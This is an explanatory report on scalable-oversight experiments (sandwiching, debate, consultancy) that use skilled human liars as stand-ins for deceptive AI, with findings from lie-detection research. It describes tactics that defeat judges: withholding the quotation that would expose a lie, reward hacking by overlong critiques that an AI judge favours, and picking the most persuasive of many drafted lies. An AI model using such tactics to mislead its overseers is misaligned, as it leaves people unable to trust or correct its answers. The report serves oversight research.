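# Human-proxy oversight experiments and skilled deceivers

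## What is a human-proxy oversight experiment?

A human-proxy oversight experiment is a study in which people play the part of a future AI system, so that researchers can test ways of supervising such a system before it exists. Usually, one person reads a document and argues for a false answer to a question about it. A second person, the judge, hasn't read the document and tries to work out which answer is true. If judges are mostly right, that is some evidence that human supervisors could get true answers from an AI system that knows more than they do, and the evidence is stronger if the people arguing for false answers were skilled liars.

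A roofer tells a homeowner that the whole roof needs replacing. The homeowner can't see the roof, wouldn't know what to look for, and has to decide whether to believe someone who would profit from the work. AI developers face the same problem in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of turning a raw language model into an assistant, people rate the model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues pointed out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that if the raters can't tell true answers from false ones, this procedure trains a model merely to sound truthful.

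"Scalable oversight" means supervision that would keep working past that point. It is still mostly a research subject. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI developer using such protocols in production.

### Sandwiching

Oversight of this kind is hard to test because, where no human knows the answer, nobody can check whether the supervisor reached it. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed a workaround she called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which a model's ability lies between those of two groups of people. The less capable group then tries to get the model to perform as well as the more capable group could have made it perform. In one of her examples, English speakers who barely know French, perhaps with a dictionary, try to train a translation model to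 the standard bilingual trainers would reach. The bilingual speakers can judge the result but must not help produce it. Cotra later stressed that the training should use no data from the experts.

The exercise is practice for a time when no group of people is more capable than the model. Cotra started from the assumption that techniques that had worked in sandwiching experiments would have a good chance of still working without the more capable group. This assumption is reasonable but could be wrong, and every experiment of this type needs some version of it.

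Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran the first test of the proposal, with two simplifications. Participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and an existing answer key replaced the experts. The model was a 52-billion-parameter assistant built at the AI company Anthropic. The two multiple-choice tasks were MMLU, a collection of exam questions running from school to professional level, and QuALITY, a set of questions about short stories of roughly 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, so they had to rely on the model to find things.

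| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY (five minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, confidence-weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did much better than either did alone, but still worse than the experts. The experiment was small, with five people on each task answering 100 questions per condition. The researchers left one person per task out of the results because that person did so well unaided that the model could barely help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which a real supervisor would not. They were overconfident in the results. When the weighted vote reached its maximum confidence of 99%, it was right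 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY.

The more important limit for this report is that the model, though unreliable, had not been told to deceive anyone. It was trained to be helpful, and participants noticed that it tended to go along with their misunderstandings. One of their better strategies was to clear the conversation, ask again and look for contradictions. This works when a model's errors are haphazard, but it would presumably work much less well on a model that consistently defended a false answer. Cotra had anticipated this gap, and wrote that she was very uncertain how far such work would apply to a model that behaves well in training and later acts against its users.

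### Debate and consultancy

To study deception, researchers need an expert with a reason to deceive, and two protocols provide one. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two equally capable experts argue for opposing answers and a less informed judge decides between them. For comparison, Michael and colleagues at New York University added consultancy, in which a single expert may be defending either answer.

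Suppose a judge must decide why a ferry company closed its northern route in 1911: because the harbour silted up (true) or because the crew went on strike over pay (false). The experts have the company's logbook, while the judge sees only what they choose to quote from it. This advantage of the experts is called the information gap.

Under the New York rules, a debate about the ferry would run as follows.

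1. The judge reads the question and both answers and gives a probability for each, say 50% and 50%.
2. Each debater defends an assigned answer in an opening statement, without seeing the other's. The dishonest debater quotes an entry from March: the crew refused to sail. The honest debater quotes a depth measurement.
3. The judge comments and revises the probabilities, then asks for another round or ends the debate.
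4. In the next round the debaters answer each other. The honest debater quotes the line after the March entry, where the crew gives its reason: the ship had run aground twice that week.
5. The judge ends the debate when another round no longer seems worth the trouble, and the last probabilities count as the verdict.

In a consultancy, the consultant is randomly assigned an answer to defend, and the judge doesn't know whether it is the correct one. Suppose the consultant is assigned the strike and quotes the same March entry. When the judge asks why the crew refused to sail, the consultant says it was about pay and quotes a complaint about wages from another page. The consultant doesn't mention the line about running aground. Nobody else has read that line, so the judge would have to guess that it exists and ask for it.

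Quotations matter in both protocols because they are the only thing an expert can't make up. In the New York experiments, a debater had up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of verified quotation, and a consultant had twice both limits. A judge who put probability *p* on the correct answer after choosing to continue *t* times scored log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*. Ending at 80% after two continuations gives about −0.42, giving up immediately at 50% gives −1, and ending at 5%, confidently believing the lie, gives less than −4. Each debater scored the logarithm of the probability that the judge left on that debater's own answer, true or false, so the scoring rewarded a debater with the false answer for deceiving the judge.

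Consultancy is a deliberately harsh stand-in for training on human feedback, since half of the consultants argue for something false. For this reason, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, think it is probably too easy a baseline for debate to beat. The even split does give the judge the same starting odds as in a debate. Consultancy is also much closer to everyday use of AI than debate is. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the person overseeing a deployed system is often deciding whether to accept one model's answer, with no opponent to object. In a gentler version, open consultancy, the consultant argues for whichever answer it takes to be right. Kenton and colleagues place the Bowman experiment in roughly that category.

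### Why people played the part of the AI

The idea of using human stand-ins is older than sandwiching. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, wanted to know whether people are good enough judges for debate to work. No AI system of the time could hold a debate worth judging, so they proposed a social science experiment with people in place of the machines. For the test to be useful, they wrote, the experimenter must know the true answer, the false one must be plausible, and the debaters must know more than the judge. The format should also suppress "tells", such as a tone of voice or a long pause, that would give away a human liar but not a machine.

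Four years later, the reason was weaker but still applied. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on the New York project, Bowman (2023) explained that his group began with human debaters because language models "weren't quite reliable enough to be interesting". The group recruited heavily from the university's debate team. Michael and colleagues describe these debaters as "a proxy for future, powerful AI systems".

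By 2026 that reason no longer held. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 as debater and consultant, and collected 507 decisions from human judges on little-known scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while reading a consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

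Human liars may still be useful, because a person who has agreed to lie hasn't had the honesty training that developers give their models. Kenton and colleagues suspect that this training handicaps a model assigned the false answer. Carro and colleagues had to require each debater to stick to a consistent line, because truthful models might otherwise have drifted towards agreeing with each other.

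### Four ways in which a stand-in can differ from the AI

People who stand in for a powerful AI system can differ from it in knowledge, persuasive skill, effort, incentives, and how much they search for a winning argument. These differences are easy to conflate under the word "capability".

Knowledge is the easiest to control, because the experimenter can create an information gap by hiding the story from the judge and can choose the gap's size. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran this hidden-story design with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, and say that their strong and weak sides differ "only in access to information". Kenton and colleagues consider that artificial. They expect the long-run difference between people and superhuman systems to include mathematical and logical reasoning and creativity as well as facts, so they added tasks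 in which the judge sees everything the debaters see but is a weaker model.

Persuasive skill is separate from subject knowledge. A chemist may understand a reaction thoroughly and still be bad at defending a false account of it. Irving and Askell worried that experts outside law, politics and philosophy may have practised only telling the truth. Persuasive skill also includes fluency. Dishonest debaters in New York often took longer to write their speeches, so the organisers held back each speech until both were in to keep the delay from revealing who was lying. Skill can also depend on how much a persuader writes and how quickly. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that an AI's lead over coached elite debaters collapsed once it had to write at human length and speed.

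Human debaters may also not try as hard as an AI would. Bowman described the incentives in the New York study as "cookies and praise", whereas an AI debater would get a training reward based on each verdict. The study also had a leaderboard, which presumably motivated competitive debaters. But some people dislike lying even when a researcher asks them to, and Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their dishonest debaters may have given up too easily.

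The last difference is optimization pressure, the amount of search or training that goes into finding arguments that win. A human debater drafts a speech, perhaps revises it, and submits it. Khan and colleagues had their models write up to sixteen versions of an argument and used another model to pick the most persuasive. Training goes much further, because it repeats the game many times and reinforces whatever wins, including habits that win through a judge's systematic mistakes. This judge exploitation can be crude. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that, in preliminary runs without word limits, a model trained to criticise answers soon dominated by writing at great length, because the AI judge favoured long texts. Human debaters might never find such a trick, or might be unwilling to use it.

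Most experiments vary only knowledge and leave skill, effort and search at whatever level the recruits bring. High accuracy therefore shows how well judges do against these particular deceivers. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies.

The experiments are not necessarily too optimistic. In a debate, the honest side is also a person with limited skill and patience, and a better honest debater would help the judge. Humans are also not always worse at deception than models, since the New York consultants deceived judges more successfully than GPT-4 did in 2023. Irving and Askell worried mainly that a method would succeed in an experiment and later fail. They also thought that comparisons, such as which of two formats works better, might carry over to advanced AI better than absolute accuracy would.

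### Honest cases and dishonest cases

A consultancy experiment measures the share of correct verdicts when the consultant defends the true answer (*H*) and when the consultant defends the false one (*D*). If a fraction *q* of the consultants are honest, overall accuracy is *qH* + (1 − *q*)*D*. With the usual even split, this is the average of *H* and *D*, which Khan and colleagues use as their main measure.

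Studying skilled deceivers requires looking at *D* by itself, because *H* and *D* can move in opposite directions and leave the average unchanged. Suppose judges are right in 80% of honest cases and 70% of dishonest ones, for an average of 75%. If more persuasive consultants take over, judges believe them more often whichever side they are on, so *H* rises to 95% and *D* falls to 55%. The average is still 75%, but liars now succeed 45% of the time instead of 30%.

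Uneven proportions make this worse. In the open consultancies that Kenton and colleagues studied, the consultant chose the right answer on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. At the top of that range, a judge who always agreed would score 88% without catching any errors. The actual judges came close to this. They found the consultant about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong, so their accuracy was high when it was right and low when it was wrong. With an even split, a judge who always agreed would score only 50%, which at least makes the failure visible.

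Every debate has one honest and one dishonest debater, so the judge's error rate is the liar's success rate. In consultancy, overall accuracy can combine results for honest and dishonest consultants, but some studies report them separately. Michael and colleagues, for example, found that dishonest human consultants fooled their judges 40% of the time. The average accuracy of about 54% in lie-detection research also combines lies and truths, and judges who are inclined to believe people do better on the truths.

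## How well do people detect lies told by ordinary liars?

People who watch a stranger make a short statement and then judge whether it was a lie are right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 54% figure comes from *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), a meta-analysis that combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 judges assessed statements by 4,435 people. The judges correctly identified 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies.

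In most of these experiments, researchers ask volunteers ("senders"), often college students, to lie or tell the truth about an opinion or about something they have seen or done, and record them. Other volunteers ("judges") watch the recordings and label each statement as a truth or a lie. In a typical study, 41 judges each saw 16 statements, each from a different sender, and a typical statement lasted 52 seconds. In almost every study, half of the statements were lies. The judges had usually never seen the sender before and had to decide on the spot. Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the judges were trained, knew the sender personally or had help from something like a polygraph.

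Accuracy varies little between studies. Average accuracy in individual groups of judges ranged from 31% to 73%, but it varied most among groups that made few judgments, as expected from chance. After allowing for chance, Bond and DePaulo estimated that the true accuracy rates of different studies had a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points.

### Motivated liars and experienced judges

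Incentives don't seem to make liars harder to catch. A little over half of the groups of senders had no special incentive to succeed, but across the whole literature judges were about as accurate with unmotivated senders (53.4%) as with motivated ones (53.9%). In 20 studies that varied the incentive directly, judges were slightly better at telling lies from truths when the senders were motivated.

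Motivation to be believed made people look less honest. In video without sound, judges believed 54% of unmotivated senders and 47% of motivated ones. In audio-only recordings, motivation made no difference. Bond and DePaulo think that people who badly want to be believed look like the popular image of a liar, whether or not they are lying.

But a student who is motivated to lie well is still an ordinary liar, so these comparisons can't show how well a practised liar would do. Preparation is a little closer to skill than motivation is, and it helped liars slightly. In 15 studies that varied preparation time, judges did worse on planned statements than on unplanned ones. A person or an AI system writing an argument for a judge can usually prepare.

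Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis included 2,842 people whose work exposes them to lies, among them police officers, judges, psychiatrists, job interviewers and auditors. These experts did no better than non-experts in 20 comparisons in which both groups judged the same statements. Across the literature, experts were somewhat more suspicious, believing 52% of statements compared with 56% for non-experts. The psychologist Paul Ekman has suggested that people in general get too little feedback on their mistakes to become good at detecting lies. That may apply to customs officers, who rarely learn which of the travellers they waved through were smuggling.

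### Truth bias and base rates

The judges did better on truths than on lies largely because they called most statements true. Timothy Levine, a communication researcher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, defines truth bias as the tendency to believe or presume that other people are honest, whether or not they are. He measures it as the share of statements that judges call honest. In Bond and DePaulo's data that share was about 57%, although only half the statements were true.

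Suppose a judge has this bias but no ability to detect lies. This judge would call 57% of all statements true, and so would get 57% of the truths and 43% of the lies right. The real judges got 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies right. Their ability therefore added about four percentage points on each kind of statement, and the 14-point gap between their accuracy on truths and on lies came from the bias.

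A suspicious judge can therefore catch more lies without being any better at telling lies from truths. Across studies, Bond and DePaulo found that groups of judges who caught more lies tended to accept fewer truths (a correlation of −0.53). The same could happen with the judges in a consultancy.

Levine (2019), in *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection*, explains the bias with his truth-default theory, which holds that people passively believe what others tell them unless something makes them suspicious, and that cooperation would be very inefficient if they didn't. The experiments may understate the bias. Bond and DePaulo point out that volunteers asked to look for lies are already thinking about the possibility, while people in everyday life accept much of what they hear without thinking about it.

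*A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examined Bond and DePaulo's data from the standpoint of this theory. The "veracity effect" is the tendency of judges to be more accurate on truths than on lies. Because of it, overall accuracy depends on the mixture of statements, and the reanalysis also took up the even split that these experiments almost always use. If a fraction *p* of statements are lies, and judges keep the habits they showed in the experiments, their overall accuracy is

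0.61(1 − *p*) + 0.47*p* = 0.61 − 0.14*p*

When half the statements are lies, this gives an accuracy of 54%. Lies may be much rarer outside the laboratory. Here is how the same judges would classify 10,000 statements if 5% were lies.

| | Judged true | Judged a lie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truths | 5,795 | 3,705 | 9,500 |
| Lies | 265 | 235 | 500 |
| Total | 6,060 | 3,940 | 10,000 |

The judges are now right about 6,030 statements, so their accuracy has risen to about 60%, although their ability has not improved. A judge who called every statement true would be right 95% of the time without detecting a single lie. Of the 3,940 statements the judges call lies, only 235, or about 6%, are lies. Since 5% of all the statements are lies, a verdict of "lie" barely raises the chance that a statement is a lie.

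The example assumes that judges don't become more trusting as lies become rarer. Bond and DePaulo make the same assumption when they estimate accuracy at roughly 60% where almost nobody lies and 48% where almost everybody does. They doubt the assumption holds in practice, because people have some sense of how common lying is in a given situation. Liars have that sense too, and would do best to lie where their targets are most trusting.

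Even much better judges would raise many false alarms if lies were rare. If someone overseeing an AI system recognised 90% of its lies and 90% of its truths, and 5% of its statements were lies, they would still wrongly flag about two true statements for every lie they caught. Experiments with equal numbers of honest and dishonest experts don't show this problem unless researchers recalculate the results for a more realistic mixture.

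### Wrong cues or weak cues?

One possible reason people are so bad at detecting lies is that they look for the wrong signs, in which case teaching them the right ones might help. When researchers asked people in 58 countries how to recognise a liar, the most common answer in 51 of them was that liars avoid your gaze, but eye contact is essentially unrelated to lying. Another possible reason is that there is very little to see, because people behave in much the same way when they lie as when they tell the truth.

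In *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) tested these explanations against each other. They collected studies from which they could calculate which behaviours went with a verdict of "lie", rather than relying on what judges said they looked for. Eye contact correlated only weakly with being judged deceptive (−0.15, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one). Judges were much more likely to disbelieve people who seemed incompetent (0.59) or ambivalent (0.49), or whose stories were implausible.

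The cues that judges rely on are mostly sensible. For example, lies contain somewhat fewer details than truths, and judges tend to disbelieve statements with few details. Across 57 behaviours, better signs of lying tended to influence judges more (a correlation of 0.59). Judges often gave weak signs too much weight, but Hartwig and Bond found no behaviour that judges consistently mistook for a sign of honesty when it indicated lying, or the reverse.

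To work out how much each explanation contributes, they used the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed to study how people judge things they can't observe directly. In its simplified form, it treats accuracy as the product of three numbers:

1. how well the available behaviours predict whether someone is lying (0.36);
2. how well the same behaviours predict the judges' verdicts (0.63);
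3. how closely these two sets of predictions agree (0.93).

The product is 0.21, which is the typical correlation between lying and being judged a liar. The third number is close to its maximum, so judges mostly rely on the right cues. Accuracy is limited mainly by the first number, which measures how well behaviour predicts lying, so better evidence would help judges more than better use of the existing evidence. Judges who used every cue consistently and in the right proportions would only raise the correlation from 0.21 to 0.36. In lens-model studies of other kinds of judgment, the first number averages 0.80. If lies were that easy to predict from behaviour, the same imperfect judges would reach about 0.47.

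The 0.93 is uncertain because no study measured it directly. Hartwig and Bond calculated it by dividing 0.21 by the other two numbers, which is valid only if the errors in the two sets of predictions are unrelated. If the errors are slightly correlated, as they are in other fields, the figure falls to between 0.73 and 0.86. A lower figure would mean that judges make more mistakes, but weak cues would still be the larger problem.

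Cues are also unstable. *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research* (Levine, 2018) discusses a later meta-analysis by Hartwig and Bond, in which all the cues measured in a single study could together separate its truths from its lies about 68% of the time. But a cue that works in one study tends to fail in the next, and can even reverse. In one experiment by Levine and his colleagues, three of four supposed signs of lying were signs of honesty in the recordings used. The two senders in those recordings also differed from each other much more than their lies differed from their truths. A judge watching a new person has no way of knowing which cue to use, even if someone who knows which statements were lies can find the useful one afterwards.

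Hartwig and Bond concluded that people's intuitions about lying are better than their stated beliefs, but Levine argues in a 2019 essay against trusting one's gut. Some researchers have claimed that people detect lies better unconsciously, or through indirect measures such as how confident they feel. Levine replies that the advantage over guessing is no larger with these methods when everyone uses the same scale, and that several attempts to repeat the findings have failed.

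### What judges can do with context

Judges detect lies considerably more accurately when they have something to compare a statement with. In the standard design, they might watch a video of a police officer interviewing a young man and be told nothing else. Useful context would include whether he is a suspect, a witness or a victim, what crime the police are investigating, and the basic facts of the case. Social Science Space's *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection* (2015), which summarises a review by Levine, reports that this kind of context has raised accuracy to as much as 75%. In another study in the review, students did little better than chance except when the interviews concerned issues on their own campus, where their accuracy reached 69%.

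J. Pete Blair, Levine and Allison Shaw ran ten studies of how context affects lie detection. Reid's *Research confirms detection of deception substantially better than chance* (2010), an article from a company that trains interrogators, quotes their explanation that, in all but one of the studies, only the contextual information varied. The senders' faces, voices and gestures were equally revealing in both conditions, so the judges' improvement must have come from the contextual information.

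Questions can help too, especially when the interviewer already knows some of the answers. Levine's review gives accuracy of up to 77% with expert questioning and 85% when interviewers held back evidence. Hartwig and Bond describe how holding back evidence works in an experiment with a staged theft. All the participants touched a briefcase, and some also stole a wallet from it. When the interviewer began by revealing that their fingerprints were on the briefcase, thieves and innocent people alike gave plausible explanations, such as having moved it while looking for something, and judges couldn't tell them apart. When the interviewer instead asked whether they had seen or touched a briefcase, without mentioning the fingerprints, the thieves often denied having been near it, which contradicted the evidence.

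Brennen and Magnussen (2022) report in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* that researchers agree nobody has demonstrated a simple verbal cue that people can use to detect lies. What a person says is useful mainly because others can check it against the facts, the person's motives or an earlier statement. The same was true in everyday life when Park, Levine and colleagues asked people in 2002 to recall a lie they had uncovered, as most of the accounts involved evidence or a confession.

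In 2006 Bond and DePaulo doubted the occasional study that reported a detection rate of about 70%. Such results came from tests with few statements, or from only some of the judges or tests, and looked to them like random variation. In 2019 Levine cited more than two dozen newer experiments with much improved accuracy, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. But he is a leading advocate of this approach, and "up to 75%" is the top of a range, not an average.

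Levine's 2018 essay describes a field trial at international airports in which security agents looked for people posing as passengers. Agents who watched for suspicious behaviour caught 3% of them, while agents who questioned passengers and assessed the content of their answers caught about two-thirds.

### From lie detection to oversight

In his 2019 essay, Levine writes that the 54% average applies when judges decide in real time, lies and truths are equally common, and judges have only the sender's behaviour to go on, without evidence or information about motives. Debate and consultancy experiments usually have the same even split but few of the other conditions. The New York judges read written arguments, saw verified quotations, could comment and ask for another round, and didn't have to decide within a minute. The 54% figure is therefore a poor predictor of how judges will do in a debate.

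Research on detecting lies can be understood as a warning about relying on demeanour, the general impression a speaker makes. Removing faces and voices seems to do little harm to judges' accuracy. Bond and DePaulo found that judges did better with a written transcript than with silent video, and not significantly worse than with sound. But a writer can still seem competent and certain, and Hartwig and Bond's results suggest that such impressions influence judges heavily. A fluent language model seldom seems incompetent or hesitant, even when it is wrong. A judge who relied on that impression would probably do no better than the people in the old experiments, and might do worse.

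The figures of 75% and 85% don't transfer directly either. The interviewer in the briefcase experiment knew something without the thief realizing it, whereas in a consultancy the expert knows more than the judge, and the only person who can answer the judge's questions may be lying. Context helps the judge less when a deceiver selects it than when it comes from another source. The dishonest consultant who lied about the ferry, for example, left out the fact that would have exposed the lie.

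Even so, the New York judges did somewhat better than the lie-detection results would suggest. Dishonest consultants fooled them 40% of the time, while Bond and DePaulo's judges believed 53% of lies. The comparison is loose because the tasks were so different, and New York's student debaters were presumably more persuasive than the average student on camera.

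## How much do deceivers differ in skill?

People differ a lot in how believable they are, whether or not they are telling the truth. They differ less, and perhaps not at all, in how easily a judge can tell their lies from their truths. An experiment with ten human liars measures how well judges do against those ten, so its value as a test of oversight depends partly on how much better another liar could have done.

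The main evidence is *Individual Differences in Judging Deception*, a second meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo (2008), which covers 247 samples and measures four kinds of difference between people. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* (Law and colleagues, 2018) is the source of the definitions in the table. The standard deviations are Bond and DePaulo's, corrected for chance. If scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average.

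| Quantity | What it measures | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge ability | Share of senders a judge classifies correctly | 0.8 |
| Judge credulity | Share of "truth" verdicts a judge gives | 5.1 |
| Sender detectability | Share of judges who classify a sender correctly | 5.5 |
| Sender credibility | Share of judges who think a sender is truthful | 11.6 |

Judges hardly differ in their ability to detect deception, which fits the earlier finding that police officers do no better than students. Senders differ about seven times as much in detectability as judges do in ability, and about twice as much in credibility as in detectability.

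### Why short tests exaggerate differences

Suppose 100 judges have the same ability, and each would be right 54% of the time in the long run. Each judges 16 statements, the usual number in these experiments. Luck alone will spread their scores with a standard deviation of about 12.5 points. Around seven judges will get at least 12 statements right, and a researcher who didn't allow for luck might take them for gifted lie detectors.

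The effect of luck shrinks as the test gets longer. With 100 statements instead of 16, the same judges' scores would have a standard deviation of about 5 points. Bond and DePaulo used this fact to separate luck from real differences. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the scores in a sample is roughly

observed variance = *V* + *c*/*n*

where *V* is the variance due to real differences between people, *n* is the number of judgments behind each score, and *c*/*n* is the part due to luck. Their samples had tests of many different lengths, so they could fit a regression line relating the observed variance to 1/*n*. Where 1/*n* reaches zero, the line gives the variance to expect on an infinitely long test, on which luck would play no part. That value is the estimate of *V*.

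For judge ability, *V* is 0.8², or 0.64. On a 16-statement test, luck adds a variance of about 155, so less than half a percent of the variation in judges' scores reflects ability. The same correction applies to senders, whose scores are also unreliable when only a few judges have seen them.

One large experiment allows a partial check without regression. *The Number of Senders and Total Judgments Matter More Than Sample Size* (Levine, Daiku and Masip, 2022) reanalysed data from 50 people who each answered eight questions on topics such as their favourite holiday destination or their parents' jobs. Each person lied in about half of their answers, and everyone judged everyone else, which produced 19,348 usable judgments, or nearly 400 per judge.

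Accuracy had a standard deviation of 3 points across judges and 8 across senders. Luck alone would give the judges a spread of about 2.5 points, so they barely differed in ability. But their willingness to believe people varied about as much (9 points) as the senders' credibility did (8 points). Bond and DePaulo estimated that credibility varies much more than willingness to believe, and we can't tell from a single group of 50 which pattern is more typical.

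### What credibility is worth to a liar

The corrected figures give a rough estimate of how often people would believe a very credible liar. Judges in Bond and DePaulo's first meta-analysis called about 57% of statements true. For a sender two standard deviations more credible than average, about one person in 44, the estimate is 23 points higher, or about 80%.

The 80% covers truths and lies together. With an average sender, judges believe 61% of the truths and 53% of the lies, a gap of eight points. If the credible sender's lies are just as hard to tell from truths, the gap stays at eight points, with judges believing 84% of the truths and 76% of the lies. The table shows the same calculation for a sender who is two standard deviations harder to detect than average, and for one who has both advantages.

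| Sender | Belief in truths | Belief in lies | Judges' average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Much more credible | 84% | 76% | 54% |
| Much harder to detect | 50% | 64% | 43% |
| Both | 73% | 87% | 43% |

Credibility alone makes a lie much more likely to succeed but doesn't change judges' average accuracy, so an experimenter who looked only at the average would conclude that a credible liar was ordinary.

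An accuracy of 43% is worse than guessing, which happens when someone's manner is misleading. Levine calls senders "matched" when they seem as honest as they are, and "mismatched" when they don't, like a relaxed liar or a nervous person telling the truth. Levine, Daiku and Masip note that accuracy on a mismatched sender can fall well below 50%.

Levine, summarising his own research in *Deception and Deception Detection*, writes that this honest-seeming manner comes from 11 behaviours and impressions that work together, and that it has little to do with actual honesty. *Lie prevalence, lie characteristics and strategies of self-reported good liars* (Verigin and colleagues, 2019) cites work in which senders' demeanour explained up to 98% of the variation in detection accuracy.

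A confident manner probably helps a deceiver less when judges have other evidence and can ask questions, though questioning doesn't always improve their judgments. Levine describes a "probing effect", in which people who hear someone being questioned find that person's answers more believable but don't judge them any more accurately. Accuracy improves only when the questions are strategic, like those in the briefcase experiment.

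### A few transparent liars

Levine suspects that average accuracy is 54% because a few people almost always give themselves away when they lie, while most lie well enough to leave judges guessing. The same average could also mean that everyone's lies are slightly visible.

Suppose 8% of senders are completely transparent, so that judges always know whether they are lying. On the other 92% the judges guess, and are right half the time. Their overall accuracy is

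0.08 × 100% + 0.92 × 50% = 54%

On this model, people in the experiments detected lies better than chance only because a few senders were transparent liars. If the researchers removed those senders, accuracy would drop to 50%. People would be unable to detect a deceiver without that weakness by demeanour.

The 8% is only an illustration. In the 2014 article that set out truth-default theory, Levine himself speculates that "some small proportion of the population are really bad liars" but gives no percentage. Targow (2020) reprints the article in *Appellant's Second Supplemental Brief*, a filing in a California murder appeal.

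He also writes that judges catch these people's lies, but the calculation assumes that judges recognise when transparent senders tell the truth as well. If only their lies are obvious, judges still have to guess when these senders tell the truth, and 16% of senders would have to be transparent to produce 54% accuracy.

Neither calculation includes truth bias, although the real judges believed 61% of truths and 53% of lies. If judges believe 61% of everything except obvious lies, then 13% of liars must be transparent to bring belief in lies down to 53%. Truth bias and a few bad liars are therefore enough to reproduce both figures.

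It also estimates that if experimenters excluded bad liars, judges would believe 61% of lies (58% with the 8% version) instead of 53%. So if bad liars were the only problem with the old experiments, those experiments would underestimate a competent liar's success by five to eight points. The difference between an average liar and a very credible one is about 23 points. Screening out people who can't lie is therefore a much weaker test than finding people whom judges readily believe.

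There is a little direct evidence of transparent liars. In one round-robin experiment, where every participant both lied and judged, the data suggested that one person was unusually transparent. But the average of 54% could also arise if everyone's detectability varied a little, so the average alone is not evidence for Levine's version.

### Transparent people or transparent statements?

A more serious objection is that a particular statement may be transparent, rather than the person who makes it. Someone might tell one lie badly because they hadn't thought about it, then tell the next one well. A researcher who records only one statement from each sender can't tell whether the statement or the sender was transparent.

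A study that records only one statement from each sender, half of them lies, can mistake judges' truth bias for a difference between senders. In a hypothetical group whose members are all equally good at lying, suppose judges correctly classify about 61% of truths and 47% of lies. The senders' scores will have a standard deviation of seven percentage points because the truth-tellers score higher than the liars, even though nobody in the group is more transparent than anyone else.

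Volz, Reinhard and Müller (2023), in *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?*, avoided this by using several messages from each sender. They analysed more than 45,000 judgments and estimated the influence of judges, senders and messages at the same time. Differences between messages explained 21% of the variance in accuracy, while senders did not differ detectably. Of that 21%, 16.8 percentage points came from whether the message was true or false, which leaves about 4 points for everything else that made one message easier to judge than another.

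They also found that judges accounted for less than 0.01% of the variance in accuracy but 46% of the variance in confidence. Some judges were therefore much more confident than others but hardly any more accurate. This is a problem for any oversight method that gives more weight to confident judges.

The result contradicts the simplest form of Levine's model, in which certain people are transparent every time. It fits better with his argument in a 2019 essay that cues to deception vary from person to person and between messages from the same person. If so, a "transparent liar" may often be someone of ordinary skill who happened to lie badly on that occasion.

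But the 45,000 judgments involve fewer than 45,000 liars, because researchers can show one recording to hundreds of judges. This makes the estimate for that recording precise without adding any variety among the senders. Rare abilities are especially easy to miss. A random sample of 60 people has only a 45% chance of including anyone from the most skilled 1% of the population. Volz and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that most ordinary senders are about equally detectable, but weak evidence about exceptional ones.

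The data that Levine, Daiku and Masip used also suggest that senders may differ somewhat in how detectable they are. Each sender in that experiment gave eight answers, and senders' detectability had a standard deviation of eight points. Luck in the judging explains little of this. If the whole spread arose because some senders happened to give answers that were easier to judge, the detectability of individual answers would need a standard deviation of more than 20 points. Volz and colleagues' figures imply a standard deviation closer to ten, after setting aside the difference between truths and lies. The comparison is rough, because the two sets of recordings may differ in other ways.

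The disagreement mostly disappears when it comes to credibility. Volz and colleagues averaged over each sender's truths and lies when they compared overall detectability, and found separately that the detectability of lies and of truths varied within senders. An honest-looking person produces this pattern, since judges do well on that person's truths and badly on the lies, and the two offset each other in the average. People can therefore show no difference in overall detectability yet differ greatly in how often they get away with lying, which is what matters for oversight.

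If statements do matter more than people, that would be bad for oversight, because a language model can write many versions of a lie and submit the best, as Khan and colleagues' debaters did. Suppose the success rates of different drafts have a standard deviation of ten points, and the model always picks the draft most likely to work. Choosing the best of sixteen would then raise the success rate by about 18 points on average, even if the model got no better at writing a single lie. A real model would choose less accurately and gain less. But small differences in skill between people don't limit this gain, because it comes from differences between one person's statements.

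### Who are the good liars?

Researchers have studied why people are bad at detecting lies far more than what makes some people good at telling them. Verigin and colleagues counted only a handful of studies that tried to measure individual differences in the ability to lie credibly. Those studies give little support to the popular idea that skilled deceivers are cold manipulators.

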